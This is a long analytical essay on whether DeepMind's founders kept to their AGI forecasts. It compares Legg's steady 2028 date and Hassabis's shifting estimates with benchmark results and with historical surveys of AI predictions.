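Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, are a common problem. Legg had given Fry very similar examples a year earlier. He said models struggled to tell which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, or to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram.

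Longer reasoning helps far less with these visual problems than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting whole families right from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A model that misreads a picture can still be wrong however long it reasons. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

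Today's systems therefore don't meet Legg's definition. The exam is a milder version of his adversarial search. It was designed to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, but without looking inside the models, and it targeted models from the spring and early summer. Newer models answer over 95% of such questions correctly, so this kind of gap can close quickly. But a team that spent two months attacking GPT-6.2 Astra itself would surely find more than 11 failures.

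The ban on tools may make the systems look worse than they are. A model with software for cropping and enlarging images might count the keys correctly.

### DeepMind's own framework

The exam covers only part of what people can typically do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, takes a much broader approach. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, monitoring one's own thinking, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

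Under the framework, an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would attempt the same unpublished tasks. The reported result for each faculty would be the share of people the system beats. Unlike the exam, the framework tests a system together with its built-in tools.

Burnell and colleagues single out systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties, and systems that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. These standards correspond only roughly to minimal and full AGI. The median standard is harder to meet than minimal AGI in one way, because half the sample is below the median on any one faculty, so most people would not beat it on all ten. But it is easier in another way, because each faculty gets one overall score. A system could beat most people at perception overall and still fail to see a few things that almost anyone can, which would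 disqualify it under Legg's test.

The framework does not yet show where today's models stand. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and notes that good tests are largely lacking for learning, attention, social cognition and self-monitoring. When DeepMind launched the framework in March, it also announced a public competition to build such tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a profile of a real system since.

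A rival framework does have scores, but they are old. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper on a Center for AI Safety website, uses a well-educated adult as its standard for AGI and adapts human psychological tests to ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Storing long-term memories, which *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test, was among the models' worst weaknesses.

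### What Hassabis said was missing

Memory was also one of the four gaps that Hassabis listed in April, along with continual learning, long-term planning and consistency.

Consistency has clearly improved. In the transcript *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis complained to Stebbings that models are "jagged intelligences", which do amazing things when a question is posed one way and fail at elementary things when it is posed another way. The families of similar questions in *Humanity's First Exam* test almost exactly this, and Hassabis was one of the exam's sponsors. Claude Fable 5.1 got whole families right 50% of the time, its successor Fable 5.2 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 92%. Some of the weakness remains, since in 8% of wrong answers the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. In October Hassabis still said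 that AGI should differ from current models by thinking consistently and having original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its developers finish training it. Legg's example is a new employee, who doesn't know everything on the first day and has to learn on the job. This is hard for a neural network because it stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so training it on new material can damage what it learned before. Hassabis said that nobody had quite worked out how to add new knowledge to a system that took months to train. The brain probably does this partly in sleep, when it replays the day's memories and merges some of them into existing knowledge. Legg has sketched a similar design for AI, in which a separate memory stores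 new information and the system gradually trains the main model on it.

Memory is closely related. A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and developers have made these windows very long. Hassabis called this "a bit brute force", because the model just keeps everything in the window. Legg had made much the same point to Patel in 2023. In June 2026 Hassabis still said that long contexts would not be enough, and that AI agents also needed to consolidate memories and avoid forgetting (图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026)). There are so few good tests of learning that outsiders can't easily tell how much this gap in memory has narrowed since April.

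Long-term planning is the hardest of the four to check. Hassabis meant plans that stretch many years ahead, but models are replaced long before anyone could watch them carry out such plans. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and by late November Kelly and colleagues were reporting results for GPT-6.2.

Shorter tasks give some indication. OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra formatting a contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. But Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that models become much less reliable as tasks get longer. This is partly because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. It can do much better if it notices and corrects its mistakes, so progress on consistency should also help with planning.

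### What the proofs show

The AI proofs of autumn 2026, which very few people could have produced, seem hard to reconcile with a list of abilities that AI lacks. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat lists proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by their difficulty. Kelly and colleagues also mention computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

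However, inconsistency matters unusually little in mathematics. A system can try a thousand approaches, and if one produces a proof that passes the computer check, the other 999 can be discarded. A system that drafted a thousand contracts and got one right would be useless. The proofs show how good AI can be at its best, so they don't answer Hassabis's complaint about its worst performance. Producing them also doesn't require a system to remember last month's work or learn a new job.

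They come closer to the Einstein test, but the AI systems had a precise question to answer, because Bernhard Riemann had stated his hypothesis in 1859. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In January 2025 Hassabis said his benchmark for AGI was whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses rather than just prove existing ones, and asked whether an AI that plays Go like a champion could have invented Go. By June 2026 he was describing learning to ask questions as AI's next hurdle.

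The Einstein test illustrates this vividly but would be difficult to run. Today's models have all been trained on text about general relativity, so a laboratory would have to train a new one on nothing written after 1911. Far less text survives from that period than developers normally use, so the model might fail simply because it had too little training data. A single modern footnote in that data could also give the answer away.

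The wording of the task would also matter. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A prompt that told the model to combine these would give away much of the insight. Even a clear pass would not satisfy Hassabis's definition, because a model could derive general relativity and still forget the conversation by the next day.

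No laboratory seems to have reported a pass. By Hassabis's standard, today's systems therefore fall short in originality and in at least some of the ordinary abilities he listed in April.

### A short forecast with a long list

It seems odd to say both that AGI needs several abilities nobody knows how to build and that it will probably arrive within five years. Researchers have worked on some of these problems for decades. For example, they were publishing papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long plan into smaller ones, in the early 1990s. The list of missing abilities may also be incomplete, because some problems only become visible after others are solved.

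If a "very good chance" means 80%, and AGI needs all four abilities on Hassabis's list, then each ability would need about a 95% chance of arriving within five years, assuming progress on each is independent. That is very high for a research problem without a known solution, so the arithmetic strengthens the objection.

But the four missing abilities are not independent. Better memory would help with both continual learning and planning, and one good idea might provide several of them at once. Nor does every missing ability need a breakthrough. Legg said some weaknesses, such as visual reasoning, can improve when developers collect the right kind of training data, while others need changes to the design. Hassabis put the chance that AI still needs breakthroughs at only about 50/50. Suppose AGI were certain to arrive within five years if no breakthroughs are needed. He would then need only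 a 60% chance of it arriving in that time if they are needed to reach 80% overall.

His list has also changed in a way that supports him. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency as missing, and said AGI was probably three to five years away. By April 2026 he had dropped reasoning from the list, and the autumn's proofs suggest he was right to. But the other three were still on it, and he had added continual learning.

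Todd gives another reason to take such forecasts seriously. He found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. This wasn't true even at Anthropic by then, and sceptics cited the prediction as hype. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, eighteen months after the prediction.

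If five-year forecasts slip by the same proportion, the AGI Hassabis predicts would arrive between 2031 and 2041. Nobody knows whether they do, because Todd looked only at the past eighteen months. His finding is good evidence against dismissing company leaders' forecasts as hype, but weaker evidence that the remaining problems will be solved on time. Legg was hopeful about memory in 2023, but three years later it is still one of the main things AI systems lack.

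### Who says AGI is already here

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was tentative when asked at a press briefing whether GPT-6 Astra marked the arrival of AGI. He said, "I think it might be about this model," and left users to decide whether it met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Constantin (2026) covered the claim under a firmer headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

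OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term used to have contractual consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems fair for Brockman's use of it. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got at least one of the 16 answers wrong for about one family in six.

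OpenAI and Jensen Huang's Nvidia benefit from the excitement, but Legg and Hassabis have an interest too, because if GPT-6 Astra is AGI, a competitor has beaten them to the goal of their careers. Hassabis, at least, has not made his definition of AGI stricter in response. He was still using the same one in October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

In 2009 Legg predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. People now deny that it has arrived, but this is almost no evidence either way, because they would also deny it if it hadn't. Legg himself is among them, and he is not a sceptic about AGI, so today's denials don't quite match his prediction.

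In his conversation with Fry, Legg expected the argument over what counts as AGI to fade. He imagined people using something like "Gemini 9", which could write poetry, plan a holiday and learn a card game they had just made up, and calling it AGI because it seemed obviously general. Current models can already do much of this, yet the argument has intensified. His two-phase test would settle it better, since anyone who thinks a system isn't AGI would have to name an ordinary task it can't do. For today's systems, the coffee mug task is one example.

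## Checking whether DeepMind's founders kept to the forecast

Legg has kept to 2028 since before DeepMind existed. Hassabis has usually stayed near 2030, but in 2025 and 2026 his forecasts moved by several years in both directions. When asked whether his view had changed, Hassabis said "Not really", which would have been a good answer from Legg but oversimplifies Hassabis's own record. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, once predicted that AGI would arrive no earlier than 2036.

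The table converts the founders' main public forecasts into calendar years. For example, "three to five years" said in January 2025 becomes January 2028 to January 2030. A forecast fits 2028 or 2030 if its range includes any part of that year. Legg gives a probability of AGI by a certain date, so the table uses that date.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Calendar years | Fits 2028? | Fits 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
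| December 2011 | Legg | Mean of 2028 | 2028 | Yes | No |
| February 2015 | Hassabis | AI worth worrying about is decades away | 2035 or later | No | No |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | At least a couple of decades | 2036 or later | No | No |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | About 2026 to 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 2028 | Yes | No |
| February 2024 | Hassabis | 20-year project on track, AGI-like systems possible within a decade | By 2034 | Yes | Yes |
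| December 2024 | Suleyman | Two to five generations of chips | About 2027 to 2034 | Yes | Yes |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | No | Yes |
| April 2025 | DeepMind | Plausible by 2030 | By 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| May 2025 | Hassabis | Just after 2030 | About 2031 | No | Narrowly not |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028 (minimal AGI) | 2028 | Yes | No |
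| January 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | No | No |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | "A very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | Yes | Yes |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | "Only a few short years away" | Too vague | | |
| September 2026 | DeepMind | AGI is close | Too vague | | |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Yes | No |
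| November 2026 | Legg | Over 50%, then 65%, before 2028 (minimal AGI) | By the end of 2027 | Slightly earlier | No |

Six of Hassabis's ten datable forecasts include 2030, but some of the ranges are so wide that they would include almost any date people seriously discuss.

### Legg's steady date

In October 2023 Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and said he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems. But when Patel asked for the most likely cause of a delay, Legg couldn't name one. All the problems he could see looked solvable with some years of work.

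On the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Hannah Fry asked Legg whether he still gave AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028. He said yes and pointed to his blog from 2009. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and that he guessed about two. Two years from then is December 2027, so his answers are consistent with each other and, give or take a year, with the 2009 post.

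Legg also told Fry that, in a talk to the heads of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, he had warned about AGI in much firmer terms: "In 10 years, we're going to have it." He may have left out the uncertainty to get their attention. If he meant it literally, he was close to certain of AGI by about 2035. That fits the 90% range in his 2009 post much better than the long tail of his 2011 questionnaire.

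Legg kept 2028 as his date for almost seventeen years, giving it in 2009, 2011, 2023 and 2025. To keep it that long, he had to grow more optimistic about the remaining years, though his target may also have become easier. He changed his central estimate in November 2026, when he raised his probability of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50% and then to 65%.

### Hassabis before 2025

Hassabis sounded much less optimistic in DeepMind's early years. In February 2015, when *Nature* published the company's work on Atari games, he told reporters that the kind of AI people needed to worry about was decades away. Since "decades" means at least two, that would be 2035 or later.

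Hassabis was responding to fears of dangerous AI that Elon Musk and others had raised, and he did not give a date for AGI itself, so he may have had something far beyond AGI in mind. But he has said that he and Legg were thinking about the dangers of AGI before they founded DeepMind. If he expected AGI by 2030, it was odd to tell the public that there was nothing to worry about for decades.

Hassabis has also described private doubts. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he recalled DeepMind's first attempts at Pong, the simplest of the Atari games. For months the program could not win a single point, and the company was running out of money. Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. His doubts didn't last, but for a while he evidently thought the founders' schedule could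 be badly wrong.

By May 2023 the public tone had changed. Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected "very capable, very general systems" in the next few years, and that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". The headline of Bove (2023), *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quotes only the first half of that estimate. The second half extends the forecast to 2033, so it is compatible with Legg's date, with 2030 and with a fair amount of delay.

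Patel interviewed Hassabis in February 2024, told him about Legg's forecast of 2028 and asked for his own date. According to the transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, he declined to give one, saying he had no "prescribed specific numbers" because human ingenuity keeps producing surprises that could move the date. He said that in 2010 the founders "thought of it as a 20-year project" and that they were on track, which he found amazing because 20-year projects usually stay 20 years away. He added that he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". He said almost the same thing in another interview later that year.

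Hassabis had told the 20-year story in nearly the same words two years before he told it to Stebbings, so he did not invent it for that occasion. But he was still recalling something from fourteen years earlier, and "a 20-year project" is not quite a prediction, because people plan projects assuming they will succeed, while forecasters have to allow for failure. His answer to Patel includes both a project that should finish in 2030 and a forecast that allows another four years for systems that are only "AGI-like".

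### A window that moved

If a forecast names a fixed date, the time remaining shrinks by a year every year. Someone who expected AGI at the end of 2030 should have said it was "about six years" away in January 2025 and "about five" in January 2026.

In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). He also said "we've had a consistent view about AGI", but he meant what AGI is, not when it will come.

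Two months later, in March 2025, Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years. This moved the midpoint of his forecast from the start of 2029 to the autumn of 2032, and no development in AI during those two months explains the change. His wording was vaguer than the news coverage suggested. He said that over the next five to ten years many of the missing abilities would appear and AI would start moving towards AGI, so it isn't clear whether he expected AGI within that period or at the end of it. In May 2025, at Google's developer conference, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said AGI would arrive before 2030, and Hassabis said just after.

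At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis returned to forecasting AGI in five to ten years. He had given the same range in March 2025, so the forecast dates had moved ten months later. This forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that DeepMind is on track, because its earliest year is 2031.

He contradicted his "five to ten years" forecast at the same event. Asked on a panel about an earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he said he was still on about the same timeline. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 implies a substantial chance of AGI within five years, which "five to ten years" rules out. Most likely, he didn't mean "five to ten years" as a strict range.

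The forecast in the 20VC interview in April was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. Taken literally, the January forecast's window opens in January 2031 and the April forecast's window closes in April 2031, so they overlap by three months.

### The forecast from Stanford

Hassabis gave his most precise forecast at Stanford in May 2026. In the university's automatic transcript, he says AGI is "only a few years away", then "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The software obviously split "2030" into two numbers, so he was not forecasting 20 to 30 years.

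澎湃新闻, a Chinese news site, reported the same remark as a forecast of three to five years, with a margin of no more than one year. The article seems to have counted the margin twice when converting the dates, because the range 2029 to 2031, three to five years after 2026, already includes it. It also places the remark two months after the April podcast. Stanford published the recording on 18 June, but Hassabis and his interviewer were discussing a speech he had made "earlier this week" at Google's May conference.

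Hassabis made one forecast, but it was given two dates and two wordings. Without the details above, he appears to have gone from "around 2030" in May to "three to five years" in June. His comments to Axios the following week agree with the transcript. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility.

In July he said AGI was "only a few short years away", which is too vague to compare with other forecasts. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, the first of his forecasts whose whole range fell before 2030.

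Hassabis's estimates of the time left until AGI have not shortened steadily, though press accounts tend to present them that way. He said three to five years in January 2025, and five to ten a full year later. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, writes that he insisted for a long time on at least five to ten years, came down to three to five at the start of 2026, and has now reached two to three. Kanchwala is more careful and calls the trajectory disputed. She repeats the Journal's statement that earlier in 2026 he gave an estimate of three to five years, but notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from Davos and from a February summit in India.

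The middle of his range shows the zigzag better than the ranges do:

| Forecast | Middle of the range |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Start of 2029 |
| March 2025 | Autumn 2032 |
| January 2026 | Mid-2033 |
| May 2026 | 2030 |
| October 2026 | Spring 2029 |

After 21 months, his dates were within a few months of where they had started. Because AGI had not arrived, they should have moved back in 2025, but by well under a year, not four and a half years.

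### Suleyman and the company

Suleyman's December 2016 estimate is the main reason to doubt the "we" in Hassabis's claim. He said AGI was at least a couple of decades away. If the three founders had agreed in 2010 that it would take around 20 years, he should have said about 14. Either he had pushed his estimate back by six years or more, or he had never shared the original one. He ran the applied side of DeepMind, which used its AI in hospitals and data centres, so he may have had less reason than Legg to think about AGI dates.

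Suleyman has since moved further than either of the other founders. He left Google in 2022 and took over Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024. That December he told The Verge that AGI was plausible within two to five generations of AI chips, at 18 to 24 months each, or three to ten years in total. By May 2026, according to a Fortune headline, he expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. That is a forecast about jobs rather than AGI, and AI could conceivably do office work without being able to learn a card game. Still, it's hard to see how a system could take over every kind of office job while falling far short of Legg's minimal AGI.

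DeepMind as a company has said less. In its April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, it called it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. The paper sets a high bar for powerful AI, which must be as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But "plausible" commits DeepMind to very little, since an event with a 20% chance is plausible. Safety researchers also have good reason to prepare for early dates whether or not they expect them. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute to study what should happen after AGI, and Constantin reported its view that AGI is close. Both statements are compatible with 2030, but the view that AGI is close would also be compatible with 2028 or 2033.

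### Why Hassabis's dates moved

A change of definition, the most charitable explanation, accounts for some of the older remarks, because "very general systems" and "AGI-like systems" are easier targets than AGI. It doesn't explain the 2025 and 2026 forecasts. Hassabis required AGI to have all human cognitive abilities both in January 2025, when he said it was three to five years away, and in October 2026, when he said two to three.

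Hassabis described the Einstein test before it had that name, asking in January 2025 whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Accounts of the test vary. In 程's version, the training data stop at 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity and his explanation of Brownian motion. In Kanchwala's version, they stop at 1911 and the target is general relativity. Both tasks are so far beyond most people that the choice between them shouldn't change the predicted date of AGI much.

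Loose speech explains more of the variation in Hassabis's forecasts. He may have a lopsided distribution in mind, with a peak around 2029, even odds of AGI by about 2031 and a long tail. He could then say "three to five years" when thinking of the peak and "five to ten" when thinking of the tail, without having changed his mind. That would fit the sudden jump of early 2025 and the contradiction at Davos. It would also mean that readers shouldn't read much into any one of his windows, including the one he gave Stebbings.

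New evidence probably explains most of the change during 2026. Hassabis said at Stanford that several things he had expected later were already happening, and that AI agents had become genuinely useful that year. He told Axios he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. Other people who follow AI closely had similar experiences. Todd had argued in March 2025 that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building better agents around them. All four have kept working so far, and the results came faster than he had projected, so forecasters had good reason to bring their dates forward in 2026.

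Hassabis's forecasts may also depend on his audience. In May he caused a stir by saying that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had deliberately used terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare. He was explaining a metaphor rather than a date, but he may choose his dates for their effect too. His 2015 and 2026 forecasts both suited what he wanted people to do. He said AGI was decades away when the public was worried about killer robots, and a few years away when he was complaining that economists weren't taking AGI seriously.

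AI companies also have self-interested reasons to predict that AGI will come soon. Such forecasts help them attract money and staff, and make their products look like steps towards something enormous. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis himself complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and suggested that part of their messaging might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. His own two-to-three-year forecast came about a month after OpenAI's president said that AGI might have arrived. It would have been awkward for Google DeepMind to insist just then that AGI was five to ten years away.

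The timing doesn't prove much, because the autumn's mathematical results came out in the same weeks and gave him a good reason to update. His earlier record also counts against the cynical reading. Through 2025 and into January 2026 he gave later dates than several of his rivals, when earlier dates would have been better for business. Kantrowitz described him as quick to call out people who hype AGI for commercial reasons. The best explanation of the record since 2025 seems to be that he spoke loosely and then honestly changed his mind. The talk of "decades" in 2015 is harder to explain that way, and may have been partly meant to reassure people.

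### Was "Not really" a fair answer?

Hassabis's "Not really" is a reasonable summary of his public statements since 2023 if it means that he had generally expected AGI around 2030 and still did. Stebbings asked about change over time, and Hassabis answered by comparing 2026 with 2010. A variation of a few years is small over that period. The midpoints of the five ranges above average about the start of 2031 and show no steady drift in either direction. In 2024, Hassabis had also given Patel the same account of a 20-year project.

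But Hassabis had changed his forecast, and recently. Three months before the podcast, he gave a window that began in 2031. He had also gone from even odds by the end of the decade to "a very good chance" within five years, which is a real gain in confidence even though the date barely moved. His remarks in 2015 don't fit a steady expectation of 2030 at all. He could have accurately said that his date had moved a good deal and was now back near the original one. Instead, "Not really" gave listeners the impression that he hadn't revised his forecast in sixteen years. Only Legg has come close to keeping the same forecast for that long.

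Hassabis's expectations about how AGI would be built also changed. At Stanford he said he would have preferred researchers to build it together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even though it would have arrived "maybe 10 years later", around 2040. Instead, a commercial race began. He attributed it to chatbots and to how well transformers turned out to learn language, which was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. The schedule he now calls on track therefore depends partly on that race and on progress he didn't foresee.

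The answer was out of date by October in any case, because Hassabis then forecast AGI in two to three years. That would be 18 to 19 years after DeepMind's founding, so his forecast had moved from the founders' 2030 most of the way to Legg's 2028.

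## Deciding how much credit the forecast earns

Legg expected AGI well before most AI researchers of his time did, but many AGI enthusiasts expected it almost as soon. He was unusual mainly in his confidence that AGI would not come late, and that part of the forecast can't be checked until the late 2030s.

### Legg's contemporaries

In March 2009, nine months before Legg published his probabilities, AGI researchers met in Washington, DC, for the AGI-09 conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 attendees, 17 of them active in AI research. Participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming superhuman.

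Two later polls asked about something closer to Legg's target. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 responses at a conference in January 2011. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Their poll defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the medians for the Washington conference.

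| Forecast | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's 2009 curve | Roughly human-level AGI | 2020 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Legg's 2011 questionnaire | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| AGI-09, 21 people | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| January 2011 conference, 35 people | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
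| Müller and Bostrom, four groups | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Legg's 2009 curve has the same 10% date as the AGI-09 participants' estimates, but the 50% dates differ by 14 years and the 90% dates by almost four decades. So Legg's colleagues were as open to an early date as he was, but they thought a late one was much more likely than he did.

Comparing Legg's forecast with those of his colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much credit he would earn if AGI arrived on time. Interpolating between the AGI-09 medians gives about a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, while Legg's curve gives 73% by the end of that year. AGI by then would therefore be about 2.4 times as likely on his forecast as on theirs, which would be decent but not overwhelming evidence that he understood the problem better. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the comparison favours his colleagues by a similar factor.

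The Turing test is an imperfect proxy for AGI, though. Some participants asked which version the survey meant, and the organisers told them to assume a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that judges in five-minute chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. If a model soon passes the one-hour test too, the participants' median forecast of 2040 will have been much too late for that test, and they may have been too cautious about AGI as well.

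Legg's date looks more ordinary beside the results of a survey from the 2011 conference in the same series. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran the survey by email, and most of the more than 200 people registered for the conference didn't answer. Respondents could also define AGI for themselves. Even so, if AGI arrives in 2029, almost 30 of them will have been right along with Legg.

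Other forecasters had published similar dates. Kurzweil's was 2029, and Tim Tyler's curve, like Legg's, peaked around 2025. But in *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler estimated when machines would become vastly smarter than people in most domains. He expected that to follow soon after human-level AI, so he was, if anything, a little more optimistic than Legg.

People further from AGI research gave much later dates. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* reports that 26 technology experts, few of whom worked on AI, gave a median date of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Goertzel and colleagues describe a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. In that poll, 41% said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never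 happen.

The gap between enthusiasts and mainstream researchers wasn't always that wide. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050, only ten years later than the AGI conference group. However, only 29% of them replied, and those who dismiss the idea of human-level AI were probably less likely to respond. The poll's target was also easier to meet than simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

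Legg's central date was therefore fairly typical of a small, self-selected group, which fits his own admission that the people he had consulted were probably not a fair sample. His 90% range was not typical even of that group.

### The habit of saying "20 years"

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of them have put it about two decades away. That date may appeal to forecasters because it is soon enough to be exciting but they won't be proved wrong for years. If people tend to say "around 20 years" whatever the evidence, we learn very little from DeepMind's founders having said it in 2010.

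The best-known evidence for this comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions in their database, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the 50% date if the forecaster gave one and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He then counted the years from each prediction to the predicted arrival.

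The most common answer was 16 to 25 years, given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Legg's 2009 forecast falls within that range: his mode was 16 years away, the midpoint of his 90% range was 18 and his mean was 19.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared these predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the failed ones had been made about as long before their target dates. They concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably reflected the same biases as the failed ones.

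Later work has challenged both conclusions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how someone reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, rather than whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

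Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The correction makes experts in general look more credible but doesn't help Legg, because AGI researchers like him were the group most likely to give the 20-year answer. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which contains 65 predictions after cleaning, shows the same split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The samples were tiny, with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other.

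AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Short forecasts come due sooner, so more of them have had time to fail. If, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, then six of the nine predictions will have failed by the end of 2010. Half of those six are 10-year forecasts, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions should therefore tend to be shorter than predictions in general. If the two groups have similar lengths, people's forecasting habits must have changed over time, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

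A direct comparison partly supports their point. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 covered a similar range of years ahead. However, the six from before 1980 were more optimistic, and most of the data come from a couple of decades, so nobody has shown that "20 years" was equally popular in every decade. A forecaster can also reasonably keep giving the same answer, because some sensible probability curves give nearly the same remaining wait year after year, as Legg's does from 2024 onwards.

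Legg has a good reply to the objection as a whole. Someone who says "20 years" out of habit would have said 2043 in 2023, but Legg still said 2028. He kept his date as it got closer, which most people would find uncomfortable if they were free to change theirs.

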